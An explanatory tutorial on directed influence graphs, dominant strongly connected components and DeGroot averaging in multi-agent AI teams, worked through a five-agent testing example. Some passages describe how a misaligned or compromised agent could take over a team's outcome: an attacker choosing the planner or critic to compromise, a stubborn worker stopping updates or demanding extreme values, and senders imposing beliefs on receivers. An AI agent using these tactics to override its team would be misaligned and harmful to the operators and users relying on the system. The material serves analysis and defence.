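# Whose objectives a multi-agent AI system ends up pursuing: directed influence and the dominant strongly connected component

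## Influence graphs and the agents that nobody outside can sway

A multi-agent AI system is a team of AI programs, or agents, that divide a task among themselves and pass each other instructions, questions and results. Many run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Each agent acts partly on what it reads from the others, so a fault in one can spread to the whole team. If one agent pursues an objective that the people running the team never wanted, does the whole team end up pursuing it?

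Whose objectives a multi-agent system ends up pursuing depends in large part on which agents influence which others. The theory behind this began with human groups. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces it to models from the 1950s in which people repeatedly shift their opinions towards those of the people they listen to. When influence runs only one way, from some members to others, the group's final opinion in these models typically comes entirely from a subgroup that nobody outside it can influence. This subgroup may be a small minority or a single member. It can be found by drawing who influences whom as arrows and reading the diagram carefully.

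### Arrows, paths and components

An influence graph shows each agent as a point, with an arrow from A to B when A's output can change what B believes or does. The arrows have a direction because influence may go only one way, as when an agent takes orders from another but has no way to reply.

In the mathematical models, each arrow also has a listening weight, which is the share of an agent's update that it gives to one source. *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) defines an influence graph as a set of agents and a set of arrows between them, with a weight from 0 to 1 on each arrow. The weights arriving at any one agent, including the weight it gives itself, must add up to 1, and a weight of zero means there is no arrow. For example, an agent that puts 0.5 on itself and 0.5 on its manager moves halfway to the manager's opinion every round.

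*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws two graphs of the same population of large language model (LLM) agents. The exposure graph has an arrow from one agent to another whenever the second has received a message from the first. The influence graph shows which of those messages affect the agent that receives them. Agents take in only part of what reaches them, so the influence graph contains only some of the exposure graph's arrows. A diagram of which agents can message each other therefore gives an upper limit on influence. If no message can enter a group of agents from outside, no outside agent can influence the group. But an agent that receives many messages and ignores them is also closed to influence, and the diagram does not show this.

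A path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and B is reachable from A if a path leads from A to B. Reachability captures indirect influence, because A may shape what B does through other agents without ever communicating with B.

A strongly connected component is a set of agents in which each can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and to which no other agent can be added without breaking that condition. Every agent belongs to exactly one component, and an agent whose influence never comes back to it forms a component of its own.

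A dominant component is a strongly connected component that no arrow enters from outside, though arrows usually leave it. "Dominant" here does not refer to size, skill or formal rank. An agent with no links to any other agent also counts as a dominant component.

### A team of five

Suppose five agents must decide how many hours to spend testing software before release. P is a planner, C is a critic, and W1, W2 and W3 are workers. Each starts with a number in mind.

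| Agent | Weight on itself | Weight on another agent | Starting position (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (planner) | 0.8 | 0.2 on C | 0 |
| C (critic) | 0.6 | 0.4 on P | 9 |
| W1 (worker) | 0.5 | 0.5 on P | 30 |
| W2 (worker) | 0.5 | 0.5 on P | 30 |
| W3 (worker) | 0.5 | 0.5 on W2 | 30 |

Each weight on another agent becomes an arrow from that agent to the one in the row. Not counting loops from an agent to itself, there are five arrows: C→P, P→C, P→W1, P→W2 and W2→W3.

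You can find the components by hand by picking an agent and listing the agents it can reach and the agents that can reach it. The agents on both lists, together with the chosen agent, form its component. P can reach everyone, including W3 in two steps through W2, but only C can reach P, so P's component is {P, C}. The same method works for the remaining agents. W1 has no outgoing arrows, so it is a component by itself. W2 can reach W3, but W3 cannot reach W2, so each of them is also a component by itself. This takes a minute for five agents, but for thousands, an algorithm that Robert Tarjan published in 1972 finds all the components in one pass, in time proportional to the number of agents plus the number of arrows.

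The last step is to check which components have an arrow coming in from outside. Arrows from P enter {W1} and {W2}, and an arrow from W2 enters {W3}. Every arrow into P or C comes from P or C, so {P, C} is the only dominant component.

The workers are a majority and agree perfectly with one another, but this has no effect on the planner (P) or the critic (C), because neither receives anything from them. W3 has no direct contact with the planner, but the planner's view still reaches it through W2, and the critic's view reaches it along the path C→P→W2→W3.

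Small changes to the table can change which agents are in the dominant component. Suppose P starts reading W3's test reports and gives them a weight of 0.01, taken from the weight on itself. This creates a loop, P→W2→W3→P, and the dominant component grows to {P, C, W2, W3}, leaving only W1 outside. An arrow of any positive weight counts for membership, but a weight of 0.01 may give W2 and W3 very little influence. If P instead stops listening to C, P alone is dominant, and C, which still listens to P, becomes a follower. If the only change were that W2 stopped listening to P, the team would have two dominant components, {P, C} and {W2}, with W3 following W2 and W1 following P.

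### Why there is always at least one

Could a team have no dominant component, so that everybody answers to somebody outside their own circle? No, and the proof is short.

The condensation of a graph has one point for each strongly connected component, and an arrow from one point to another whenever some agent in the first component has an arrow to some agent in the second. For the team of five, it has four points, with arrows from {P, C} to {W1} and {W2}, and from {W2} to {W3}.

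The condensation never contains a cycle. Veerman and Lyons (2020) explain why in *A Primer on Laplacian Dynamics in Directed Graphs*. If arrows led from component X to component Y and back to X, by any route, then every agent in X could reach every agent in Y and vice versa. X and Y would then be parts of one larger component, which contradicts the requirement that each component be as large as possible.

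A walk that starts at any point of the condensation and follows arrows backwards must eventually stop, because there are finitely many points and, with no cycles, the walk can never return to one it has left. It can stop only at a point that no arrow enters, which is a dominant component. For example, a walk from W3 goes back to W2, then to {P, C}, where it ends.

Since the walk can begin anywhere, every agent either sits in a dominant component or is reachable from one. This holds even for teams with no hierarchy. If every agent can influence every other, the whole team is a single dominant component, but knowing this doesn't help much in predicting whose objectives the team ends up pursuing, because that depends entirely on the weights.

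Proskurnikov and Tempo note that some agent can reach all the others exactly when there is only one dominant component. In *The forest consensus theorem*, Chebotarev and Agaev (2013) work through an example with seven agents and two dominant components, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, both of which can reach agents 6 and 7. Unless the two components agree, agents 6 and 7 end up somewhere between them.

This analysis assumes that the graph is fixed. In practice, messages fail to arrive, and agents join late or stop reading. Winkler, Schwarz and Schmid (2016), in *Consensus in Rooted Dynamic Networks with Short-Lived Stability*, study computers that must agree on one value while an adversary decides, round by round, which messages get through. Each round has its own graph, and so its own dominant component or components. They give an algorithm that works if every round has exactly one dominant component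 and if, at some stage, the same agents make up that component for D + 1 rounds in a row, where D is the number of rounds that information from a lasting dominant component needs to reach everyone. They also prove that D rounds are too few. Their setting differs from a team that averages opinions, but there too, a component that is dominant only briefly may not determine the outcome.

### Other names, and arrows that point the other way

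The dominant component has several other names. Winkler and colleagues call it a root component, Proskurnikov and Tempo a closed component, and Chebotarev and Agaev a basic bicomponent. In *Topological Clusters in Multi-Agent Networks* (2023) it appears as a "leader-like strongly connected component". Veerman and Lyons call it a cabal, or a leader if it has one member. Some authors call it a "source component", because a source is a point with no incoming arrows.

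The direction of the arrows is more likely to mislead a reader than the differing names, because, as Veerman and Lyons point out, there is no standard. They draw arrows from influencer to influenced, following the flow of information, as do the arrows above. Other papers draw an arrow from the listener to the agent it listens to, much as "follows" works on social media. *On graph theoretic results underlying the analysis of consensus in multi-agent systems* (Chebotarev, 2009) does this, so the agents that nobody outside can sway form a "sink", a component that no arrow leaves. In 2013, Chebotarev and Agaev pointed the arrows in the direction of influence.

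Mixing up the two conventions can lead someone to identify the wrong agents as dominant and put the safeguards on them. If the arrows in the graph 1→2←3 run from influencer to influenced, agents 1 and 3 are each dominant and agent 2 listens to both. If they run from listener to source, agent 2 is the only dominant one and the others listen to it.

Tables of weights hold the same trap. Liu and colleagues put the weights that an agent gives to its sources in that agent's row, so each row adds up to 1. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, put them in the agent's column, so the columns add up to 1. A quick check usually settles it: whichever lines sum to 1, rows or columns, belong to the listeners. (If both do, there is nothing for it but to read the definitions.)

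### Position, behaviour and objective

So far we have described each agent by a number of hours, which is its position, meaning its current opinion, estimate or choice. An agent's behaviour is what it does, and what others can see of it. Its objective is what it is trying to bring about. In mathematical models, the objective is a cost function, a formula that gives each outcome a score, which the agent tries to make as small as possible.

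The simplest models let agents read one another's positions directly. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2024) drop that assumption in *Strong Convergence of a Random Actions Model in Opinion Dynamics*. Each agent has a hidden position between 0 and 1. In each round it takes one of two visible actions, and its position is the probability that it takes action 1. Its neighbours see and adjust to only these actions, so an agent at 0.7 looks fully in favour in about seven rounds out of ten and fully opposed in the rest.

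Group pressure can also make an agent act differently from its private opinion. In *On the Convergence of an Opinion–Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (Song, Fontan and colleagues, 2026), an agent's public action is a mixture of its private opinion and the group's average action. With equal parts of each, an agent whose opinion is 0.9 in a group whose average action is 0.1 will act at 0.5. Aranda and colleagues model agents that go silent when they are in a minority. In one version of their model, a silent agent loses its outgoing arrows until it speaks again, so its behaviour changes the influence graph itself.

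An agent's objective is harder to observe than its position or behaviour. Two planners could both propose zero hours of testing, one to meet a tight deadline set by the operators and the other because it wants a flaw to reach the users. They hold the same position and, for now, behave the same way. Conversely, P and C might both want a reliable release and still disagree by nine hours about how much testing it needs.

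If the workers drift from 30 hours towards the planner's figure, they have adopted its position, but not necessarily its aims. W1 may test for less time and still be trying to catch bugs. This may not reassure users much, since the software ships with hardly any testing either way. The difference shows when something comes up that the planner never mentioned. A worker that still wants reliable software will probably report a serious flaw if it finds one, whereas a worker that has adopted a hostile planner's objective will probably keep quiet.

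A misaligned agent has objectives that differ from those its operators intended, whatever the cause. A compromised agent is one that an outside party has taken over or corrupted. An agent can be both, since an attacker may give it a new objective, but neither condition implies the other. Faulty training can misalign an agent without an attacker. An attacker who feeds the critic forged test results has compromised it, even though the critic still has the objectives its operators intended and is pursuing them with false information.

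The influence graph is the same whether an agent is bad because of an attack or a training fault. A bad W1 or W3 can sway nobody, a bad W2 can sway W3, and a bad P or C can reach the entire team. An attacker who knows the graph can choose which agent to compromise, and will choose the planner or the critic. A training fault appears wherever the faulty model is running, and may affect all five agents at once if they share that model.

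## Why repeated averaging settles on the dominant component's positions

If the five agents of the testing team keep averaging with the weights in their table, they all end up at 3 hours. The three workers started at 30, but their starting value doesn't affect the result, which would still be 3 if they had started at 300.

The averaging rule is DeGroot's model. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, credits it to the statistician Morris DeGroot, who introduced it in 1974. In every round, each agent takes a weighted average of its own position and the positions of the agents it listens to, and adopts the result. The weights never change. In symbols,

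x(t+1) = W x(t)

where x(t) lists the agents' positions after t rounds and W is the table of listening weights. The entry w_ij, in row i and column j, is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, so every row sums to 1. For the planner this comes to x_P(t+1) = 0.8 x_P(t) + 0.2 x_C(t).

DeGroot wanted a way for a panel of experts to merge their probability estimates without anyone having to see all of them. As Proskurnikov and Tempo recount, the social psychologist John French had already published a special case of DeGroot's method, with equal weights, to measure how much power each member has over a group's opinion. French's question is much closer to the question of whose objectives a multi-agent AI system ends up pursuing.

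The averaging rule is naive because agents who repeat it count the same evidence again each time it comes back to them through someone else. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, point out that a single round can be exactly what a careful statistician would do with independent noisy reports. Whether language model agents update in a similar way has to be tested by experiment. The rule is appealing because we can calculate exactly where it leads.

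| Round | P | C | W1 and W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 5.40 | 15.00 | 30.00 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 3.96 | 8.40 | 22.50 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 3.38 | 5.46 | 15.45 |
| 5 | 2.97 | 3.06 | 3.53 | 7.29 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.01 | 3.21 |

### Why the workers' 30s disappear

The proof works for any team with a single dominant component, as long as at least one agent in that component gives some weight to its own position.

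Start with the component itself. No arrow enters it, so its members average only one another's positions, and they move exactly as they would if the rest of the team did not exist. If you list the members first, the table of weights falls into blocks:

```
W = | A  0 |
    | B  Q |
```

A holds the weights that members give each other, B the weights that followers give to members, and Q the weights that followers give to themselves and to other followers. The block of zeros represents the missing arrows. Members give no weight to followers, so each row of A sums to 1 by itself.

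Next, the members come to agree. An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest position in the component never rises and the lowest never falls. Paths connect all the members, and self-weight allows a path to be lengthened by a round where the timing would otherwise not match, so after some number of rounds k, every member's position includes a contribution from every member's starting position. If δ is the smallest weight on any of these contributions, every member's new position gives at least δ weight to the old highest position and at least δ to the old lowest. The highest position has therefore fallen by at least δ times the width of the range, and the lowest has risen by at least as much. Every k rounds, the width shrinks to at most 1 − 2δ times what it was, so it goes to zero.

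For P and C, one round is enough and δ is 0.2, so at most 60% of the gap remains after each round. The gap actually shrinks to 40% of its size each round, from 9 to 3.6 to 1.44.

Each follower is reachable from the dominant component, so after m rounds, where m is the number of followers, at least some positive fraction ε of every follower's position comes from members. That weight stays with the members' positions because members average only with each other. The weight on the followers' starting positions is therefore at most 1 − ε after m rounds and at most (1 − ε)² after 2m rounds, and it continues to shrink toward zero. W1, for example, keeps half of its own position each round. After ten rounds, its original 30 hours has a weight of 1/1024 and contributes about two minutes of testing to its position.

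The same argument applies if we count from a late round, when the members have nearly agreed. Each follower's position then approaches theirs.

### Influence shares

So the consensus is a weighted average of the members' starting positions, and the weights in it are the influence shares. Golub and Jackson have a neat way of finding them. Write s for the row of shares. The team ends up in the same place whether you call round 0 or round 1 the start, so s x(0) = s W x(0) for every possible set of starting positions. This can hold only if

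s = s W

A row of numbers with this property is a left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1, and scaling it to sum to 1 gives the shares. For a single agent i, the equation becomes s_i = Σ_j s_j w_ji. That is, agent i's share is the sum of its listeners' shares (including i's own), each multiplied by the weight that listener gives to i.

W1 has no listener except itself, so s_W1 = 0.5 s_W1, which only zero satisfies. The same goes for W3. W2's only other listener is W3, whose share is zero, so W2's share is zero too. With those three shares at zero, the equation for P is s_P = 0.8 s_P + 0.4 s_C, so P has twice C's share. P's share is therefore 2/3 and C's is 1/3, and the consensus is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 9 = 3. *Pinning consensus in networks of multiagents via a single impulsive controller* (2013) gives the general pattern, in which every member of the dominant component has a positive share and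 everybody else has zero.

Proskurnikov and Tempo describe a second way to think about the shares, which treats the listening weights as probabilities. Each step traces an agent's position back one round to a single source, chosen at random according to that agent's weights, and the next step does the same for the source. A trace that starts at W3 eventually reaches W2 and then P, after which it moves between P and C forever, spending two thirds of its time at P.

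Suppose that P now starts reading W1's reports. It gives them a weight of 0.1 and cuts its own self-weight from 0.8 to 0.7. W1 joins the dominant component, and the equations become

- s_P = 0.7 s_P + 0.4 s_C + 0.5 s_W1
- s_C = 0.2 s_P + 0.6 s_C
- s_W1 = 0.1 s_P + 0.5 s_W1

The influence weights are now about 0.588 for P, 0.294 for C and 0.118 for W1, and still zero for W2 and W3. The consensus rises from 3 hours to about 6.2, and W1's position of 30 hours contributes about 3.5 of those hours.

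W1's share is a little larger than the weight that P gives it, and this isn't a rounding error. An agent's share also depends on how firmly it holds on to its own position. If W1 kept 0.9 of its own position each round and gave P only 0.1, its share would rise to 0.4, level with the planner's, and the team would settle at 13.8 hours, even though P would be paying W1 no more attention than before. An agent gains influence by listening less. (An agent that never updates is the extreme case.)

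Weak links also affect the consensus. When P gives W3 a weight of 0.01, as in the earlier variation on the team, W2 and W3 get shares of only about 0.013 each, but their starting positions are so far from the others' that the consensus still moves from 3 to 3.7.

Concentrated influence is a problem even when no agent means harm. Golub and Jackson consider agents who start with independent, noisy estimates of the same quantity, and prove that the group's consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence share shrinks to zero. If the dominant component consists of P and C, adding a thousand more workers does not dilute P and C's errors.

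### The exact condition for consensus

Repeated averaging guarantees agreement if and only if there is exactly one dominant component. If there are two, neither influences the other, so they agree only if their starting positions happen to average to the same number.

Much of the literature states this condition in terms of a spanning tree, a set of arrows that leads from one agent, the root, to every other agent by exactly one path. In the team of five, the arrows C→P, P→W1, P→W2 and W2→W3 form a spanning tree with root C. *Coordination in multiagent systems and Laplacian spectra of digraphs* (Chebotarev and Agaev, 2009) gives the condition in both forms. They are equivalent because any agent that reaches all the others can be the root of a spanning tree, and such an agent exists exactly when there is a single dominant component.

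Consensus can also be tested without a graph. According to *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019), the agents reach consensus if and only if some power of W has a column with no zeros. Each entry of W multiplied by itself t times is the weight of one agent's starting position in an agent's position after t rounds. A column without zeros therefore means that one agent's starting position has reached every agent by the same round.

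The graph condition alone does not guarantee consensus when agents update in rounds. If P and C start at 0 and 9 and each copies the other completely, they move to 9 and 0, then back to 0 and 9, and never settle. This happens because influence can return to the agent it came from only after an even number of rounds. A component is aperiodic if no whole number greater than 1 divides the lengths of all its loops. Proskurnikov and Tempo state that the agents reach consensus from all starting positions if and only if there is one dominant component and it is aperiodic.

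One self-weight anywhere in the component guarantees this, because it is a loop of length 1, but it isn't necessary. Golub and Jackson give an example of three agents with no self-weights. Agent 1 splits its attention equally between 2 and 3, agent 2 copies 1, and agent 3 copies 2. The loops have lengths 2 and 3, and the agents converge with shares of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. If agent 3 copies agent 1 instead, every loop has an even length, and the positions swing back and forth forever.

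### The same process without rounds

Engineers often let the agents move continuously. Each agent drifts towards the agents it listens to, at a speed proportional to its distance from them:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij (x_j − x_i)

Here a_ij is how strongly agent j pulls on agent i. These numbers need not sum to 1. For the whole group, the equation is dx/dt = −L x, where L is the Laplacian matrix. Its off-diagonal entry in row i and column j is −a_ij, and its diagonal entry in row i is the sum of all the pulls on agent i, so each row sums to zero. For instance, the planner's row has 0.2 in the planner's own column, −0.2 in the critic's column and zeros elsewhere.

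Running the continuous process in steps of length τ gives DeGroot's rule with W = I − τL, where I is the matrix that leaves every position unchanged. In the continuous process, the influence shares satisfy s L = 0, and for the team they are again 2/3 and 1/3. Loops are no longer a concern, because agents that move continuously towards each other cannot swap places. The two agents that kept swapping positions did so because their steps were too long. If each moves only halfway towards the other, they meet in the middle after one round.

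L also gives the number of separate final positions a group can have. This is the number of times zero occurs among its eigenvalues, and it equals the number of dominant components. Chebotarev found that a 2007 survey by Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray had mistakenly used the number of all strongly connected components. The team of five has four of those, so the survey's formula would allow it to split into four camps that disagree permanently, but it always reaches agreement because only one of the four is dominant.

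### Two dominant components

Abelson, who proposed the continuous model, was bothered by how easily such models produce agreement. Proskurnikov and Tempo quote him asking "what on earth one must assume" to get the lasting divisions that real communities have. One possible assumption is that the network has a second dominant component.

The forest consensus theorem, which Chebotarev and Agaev published in 2013, covers every influence graph with fixed weights, however many dominant components it has. It gives the final positions as J x(0), where the entry of J in row i and column j is the fraction of agent i's final position that comes from agent j's starting position. The theorem calculates these fractions from forests. Each forest is a set of arrows that forms one tree for each dominant component, rooted in that component, so that the trees together cover all the agents. A forest's weight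 is the product of the weights on its arrows. The fraction for i and j is the total weight of the forests in which i is in a tree rooted at j, divided by the total weight of all the forests.

With just the planner and the critic, there are two trees to list. The arrow P→C has weight 0.4 and makes P the root, and the arrow C→P has weight 0.2 and makes C the root. The shares are 0.4/0.6 and 0.2/0.6, as before. (The workers' arrows multiply both trees by the same factor, which cancels out.)

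Chebotarev and Agaev's seven-agent example, in which {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5} are dominant, has 32 forests with a total weight of 750.

| Agents | Starting positions | What determines the result | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0, 6 | shares of 1/3 and 2/3 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 9, 10 | shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 | 7 |
| 6 | any | 60% from {1, 2}, 40% from {3, 4, 5} | 5.2 |
| 7 | any | 12% from {1, 2}, 88% from {3, 4, 5} | 6.64 |

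You can check the last two rows without drawing any forests. Once positions stop changing, a follower's position must equal the weighted average of its sources' positions. Agent 6 weighs the first group against the second at 3 to 2, so its position is (3 × 4 + 2 × 7)/5 = 5.2. Agent 7 has no direct link to agents 1 and 2, so the first group influences it only through agent 6. It weighs the second group against agent 6 at 4 to 1, so its position is (4 × 7 + 5.2)/5 = 6.64.

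Suppose an attacker takes control of the second group and raises its final position by 10. Agent 7's final position rises by 8.8 and agent 6's by 4, while agents 1 and 2 do not move. With two dominant components, the system may have no single objective, and a bad agent's influence depends on which agent is being influenced.

Agreement among all the agents doesn't prove that there is only one dominant component. In Chebotarev and Agaev's example, the first group starts at 1 and 10, the second starts at 5, 7 and 9, and all the agents end up at 7. The two groups agree by coincidence, and a small change to either would separate them.

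### How long it takes

How long the agents take to get close to their final positions depends mainly on λ₂, the eigenvalue of W with the second-largest absolute value. For a team that reaches consensus, |λ₂| is below 1, and each round multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the remaining disagreement by λ₂. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, give a convergence time proportional to 1/log(1/|λ₂|), which becomes very long as |λ₂| approaches 1.

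For the team of five, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.4 and 0.5, which occurs three times. The gap between P and C is multiplied by 0.4 each round. The 0.5s come from the workers, who each keep half of their own position, and because 0.5 is larger than 0.4, the workers limit how fast the team settles. W3 takes longest because it follows W2, which itself follows P. This extra step adds a factor of t, so W3's distance from the consensus shrinks roughly like t × 0.5^t. After ten rounds W1 is within a minute of the final 3 hours, while W3 is still more than twelve minutes away.

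Agents that put most of their weight on their own positions can take far longer to reach consensus. If P gives C a weight of only 0.002 and C gives P 0.004, the influence shares are still 2/3 and 1/3, and the consensus is still 3. But λ₂ is now 0.994, so the gap between P and C takes about 115 rounds to halve. After 20 rounds, P is at 0.34 and C is still above 8. The workers, who update as fast as before, have followed P almost exactly and are all at about 0.3. C has had little effect on them so far, despite its 1/3 share of the influence.

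For a team that exchanges a few messages and then ships its software, the agents' positions after those few rounds matter more than the eventual consensus. In the short run, an agent's direct sources can count for much more than the influence shares suggest, and its own starting position counts too. After three rounds with the original weights, W1's starting position of 30 still makes up an eighth of the weighted average that gives its current position.

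Golub and Jackson survey several results in which insularity slows convergence, either because members of a group listen mostly to each other or because only a narrow bridge connects the groups. They also stress that the speed of convergence is separate from how evenly influence is spread. If everyone listens only to one agent, the group immediately adopts that agent's initial opinion.

### When links come and go

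The proof assumed that the weights stay the same. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that there are many extensions to weights that vary over time. The basic one looks at stretches of rounds of limited length and combines the graphs in each stretch into one, which contains every arrow that appears at least once. The agents reach consensus if every combined graph has a spanning tree, every agent always keeps some weight on itself, and the nonzero weights never fall below some fixed minimum. This holds even if no single round's graph has a spanning tree. If all the graphs from some round onward lack a spanning tree even when combined, consensus fails for at least some starting positions.

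Suppose P and C take turns listening to each other, P in one round and C in the next, with the usual weights. In any single round, one of them hears nobody and looks like the only agent in charge. Over two rounds they influence each other, and they do reach agreement, at about 3.5 hours if P listens first and about 2.1 if C does. Whoever listens first loses some influence, because the other then hears a position that has already shifted.

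A brief link can change the position the agents eventually agree on, but not whether they agree. Chebotarev and Agaev show that with fixed weights, the average of the agents' positions, weighted by their influence shares, stays constant. For the original team, it is 3 at the start and after every round. Anything that changes this average, even once, permanently changes the outcome.

Suppose P reads one message from W1, in the first round only, with a weight of 0.1 taken from P's self-weight. P then moves to 4.8 instead of 1.8, C moves to 5.4 as before, and their weighted average becomes 2/3 × 4.8 + 1/3 × 5.4 = 5. The whole team now settles at 5 hours. W1's message adds two hours to the result, even though an influence graph drawn from the second round onwards would show W1 influencing no one.

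## Leaders, stubborn agents and followers that keep their own view

Once the planner P starts reading W1's reports, W1 has an influence share of about 0.118 and the testing team settles at about 6.2 hours. Suppose W1 then stops updating and repeats "30 hours" every round. P still gives W1 a weight of only 0.1 and nothing else changes, but the whole team ends up at 30 hours.

This happens because W1 has changed the influence graph. When an agent ignores its sources, every arrow into it disappears. P→W1 is gone but W1→P remains, so W1 is now the only dominant component.

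Proskurnikov and Tempo call an agent stubborn if its position never changes, whatever the others think. In the table of weights, it has a self-weight of 1. W1's influence rises steadily as its self-weight approaches that value:

| W1's self-weight | W1's influence share | Consensus (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.118 | 6.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 13.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 |

The weight that P gives to a stubborn W1 affects how quickly the team reaches consensus at 30 hours, but not the consensus itself. With a weight of 0.1, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights that P and C give themselves and each other is about 0.937, so their distance from 30 halves about every 11 rounds. After ten rounds, P is at 17 hours and C at 14.5. If P gives W1 a weight of 0.01 and keeps the rest for itself, halving the distance takes about 104 rounds, and P is at 4.9 hours after ten. A team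 that stops talking after ten rounds is therefore much safer with the smaller weight.

A stubborn agent influences others only if at least one of them reads its output. In the original team, no other agent reads W3's output, so making W3 stubborn would have changed only its own final position.

P and C lose all their influence on the final result, even though they listen to each other as much as before. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) gives the general result that if a stubborn agent can reach an ordinary agent, directly or through others, the ordinary agent's starting position has no effect on the final result. An ordinary agent can therefore lead only if no stubborn agent can reach it.

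### Leaders by design

Engineers often want this effect. In leader-follower consensus, they fix one agent's position and let the others reach it by exchanging information with their neighbours. *Focused First-Followers Accelerate Aligning Followers with the Leader in Reaching Network Consensus* (Cao, Olshevsky and Xia, 2014) gives the example of a team of robots that must gather at a place only the leader knows. If the followers can all influence one another and at least one of them receives information from the leader, they all converge to the leader's position, whether the leader is a trusted controller or a compromised worker.

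Cao and colleagues study how to speed this up. They call the agents that hear the leader directly "first followers", and prove that everyone converges faster if the first followers pay less attention to the other followers. In the testing team with a stubborn W1, P is the only first follower. If P stops listening to C and adds that weight to its own, the largest eigenvalue falls from 0.937 to 0.9, and the distance to 30 halves about every 7 rounds instead of every 11. So the critic was slowing the takeover, but it could not have prevented it. (Links between two first followers are different. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, removing such a link slows convergence.)

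An outsider can also steer a group without making any of its members stubborn. *Fiedler-Based Characterization and Identification of Leaders in Semi-Autonomous Networks* (Matmon and Zelazo, 2025) models leaders that keep listening to their neighbours but are also pulled by a constant outside command. It represents each command as an extra point in the graph with an outgoing arrow and no incoming ones. The command is then the stubborn agent, and if there is only one command, the whole group ends up at the value it sets. An instruction file that an agent rereads every round could play the same role.

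Matmon and Zelazo also give a method for finding the steered agents from the group's movements, without knowing who is linked to whom. They prove that the steered agents can be distinguished from the others under certain conditions, including that no two steered agents are directly linked and that the other agents have enough links with each other.

### Several stubborn agents

If C also stays fixed, at 9, W1 no longer determines the outcome alone. P gives a weight of 0.2 to C, 0.1 to W1 and 0.7 to itself, so it settles at 16 hours, the solution of 0.3 x_P = 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 30. W2 and W3 settle at 16 hours too, because they follow P.

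For any number of stubborn agents, list them first and divide the table of weights into blocks as before, with B for the weights that followers give to stubborn agents and Q for the weights that followers give to themselves and one another. Once the followers have stopped moving, each is at the average of its sources, so x_F = B x_L + Q x_F, where x_L lists the stubborn agents' positions and x_F the followers'. Solving for x_F gives

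x_F = (I − Q)⁻¹ B x_L

This works if every follower is reachable from some stubborn agent. Each row of (I − Q)⁻¹ B gives the fraction of one follower's final position that comes from each stubborn agent. These fractions are never negative and add up to 1. Each fraction is also the probability that tracing the follower's position back through its sources at random, as before, ends at that stubborn agent. For P, the probabilities are 2/3 for C and 1/3 for W1.

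The followers must therefore end up between the stubborn agents. This can also be shown without the formula. Suppose some follower ended up above every stubborn agent, and take the highest such follower. Its position is an average of its sources' positions, and none of them is higher, so they must all equal its own. The same applies to their sources, and so on back along the path to a stubborn agent, which would have to be just as high, contradicting the assumption.

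When positions have more than one dimension, such as a robot's place on a map, the followers finish inside the convex hull of the leaders, the smallest shape without dents that contains every leader. For three leaders, it is the triangle between them. *Containment Control for a Social Network with State-Dependent Connectivity* (2014) proves this containment for followers whose links depend on their current positions, provided there is always a path from some leader to each follower. Engineers use the result to keep a group of vehicles inside a safe area by placing a few leaders around its edge.

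The guarantee is much less useful when a leader is hostile, because that leader can stretch the hull. If W1 demands 300 hours instead of 30, P goes to 106, even though C is still at 9. An honest stubborn agent prevents W1 from having all the influence, but with plain averaging W1 can make up for a small share by taking a more extreme position. Filtering rules that discard extreme values are a response to this problem.

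### Which beliefs senders can impose

A dominant component with several members affects everyone outside it much as a stubborn agent does, because outsiders' views never reach it. In *Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs*, Salami, Ying and Sayed (2016) call such a component a sending sub-network and the groups of agents it influences receiving sub-networks. Each agent in their model also has its own evidence, and holds a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state of the world. In each round, the agent receives a private signal and updates its belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. It then averages the result with the updated beliefs of its sources.

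Each sending sub-network learns the state that its own data indicate, and different sub-networks may observe different things. If the receivers' signals cannot distinguish the senders' states from the receivers' own true state, the receivers eventually divide all their belief among the senders' states, in proportions given by the same formula as for stubborn agents. Salami and colleagues call this "total influence" or "mind-control".

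Good private evidence can keep senders from fully controlling a follower's belief. In one example from Salami and colleagues, agent 3 gives a weight of 0.1 to agent 1, 0.2 to agent 2 and 0.7 to itself. If its own signals are uninformative, it ends up with a probability of 1/3 for agent 1's state and 2/3 for agent 2's. Salami and colleagues then let agent 3 see coin tosses that come up heads 80% of the time in its own true state, but only 40% or 30% of the time in the senders' states. Agent 3 still doesn't learn the truth, but its belief never settles, because the tosses keep conflicting with what it hears. A worker that can run the software's tests itself is in a similar position.

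In a later paper, *Belief Control Strategies for Interactions over Weakly-Connected Graphs*, Salami, Ying and Sayed (2018) ask which beliefs the senders could impose if they could influence how much the receivers trust each sender, for example through advertising. They find that the receivers' links to one another limit which beliefs the senders can impose.

One example has two sending sub-networks and three receivers. Salami and colleagues fix the weights among the receivers and look for weights on the senders that would produce a chosen set of final beliefs. They can get the receivers to assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75 to the first sender's state, but not 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. The second set is impossible because the second receiver gives weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 to the first receiver, itself and the third, which would contribute 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.34 to its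 belief. This already exceeds the target of 0.2, and the senders can only add to it.

In general, the contribution from the receivers must be below the target for every sender that an agent hears directly, and exactly equal to the target for every other sender. An agent that hears no sender directly can only end up somewhere between the receivers it listens to. If it listens to only two receivers, and they end up at 0.2 and 0.3, the senders cannot bring it to 0.5.

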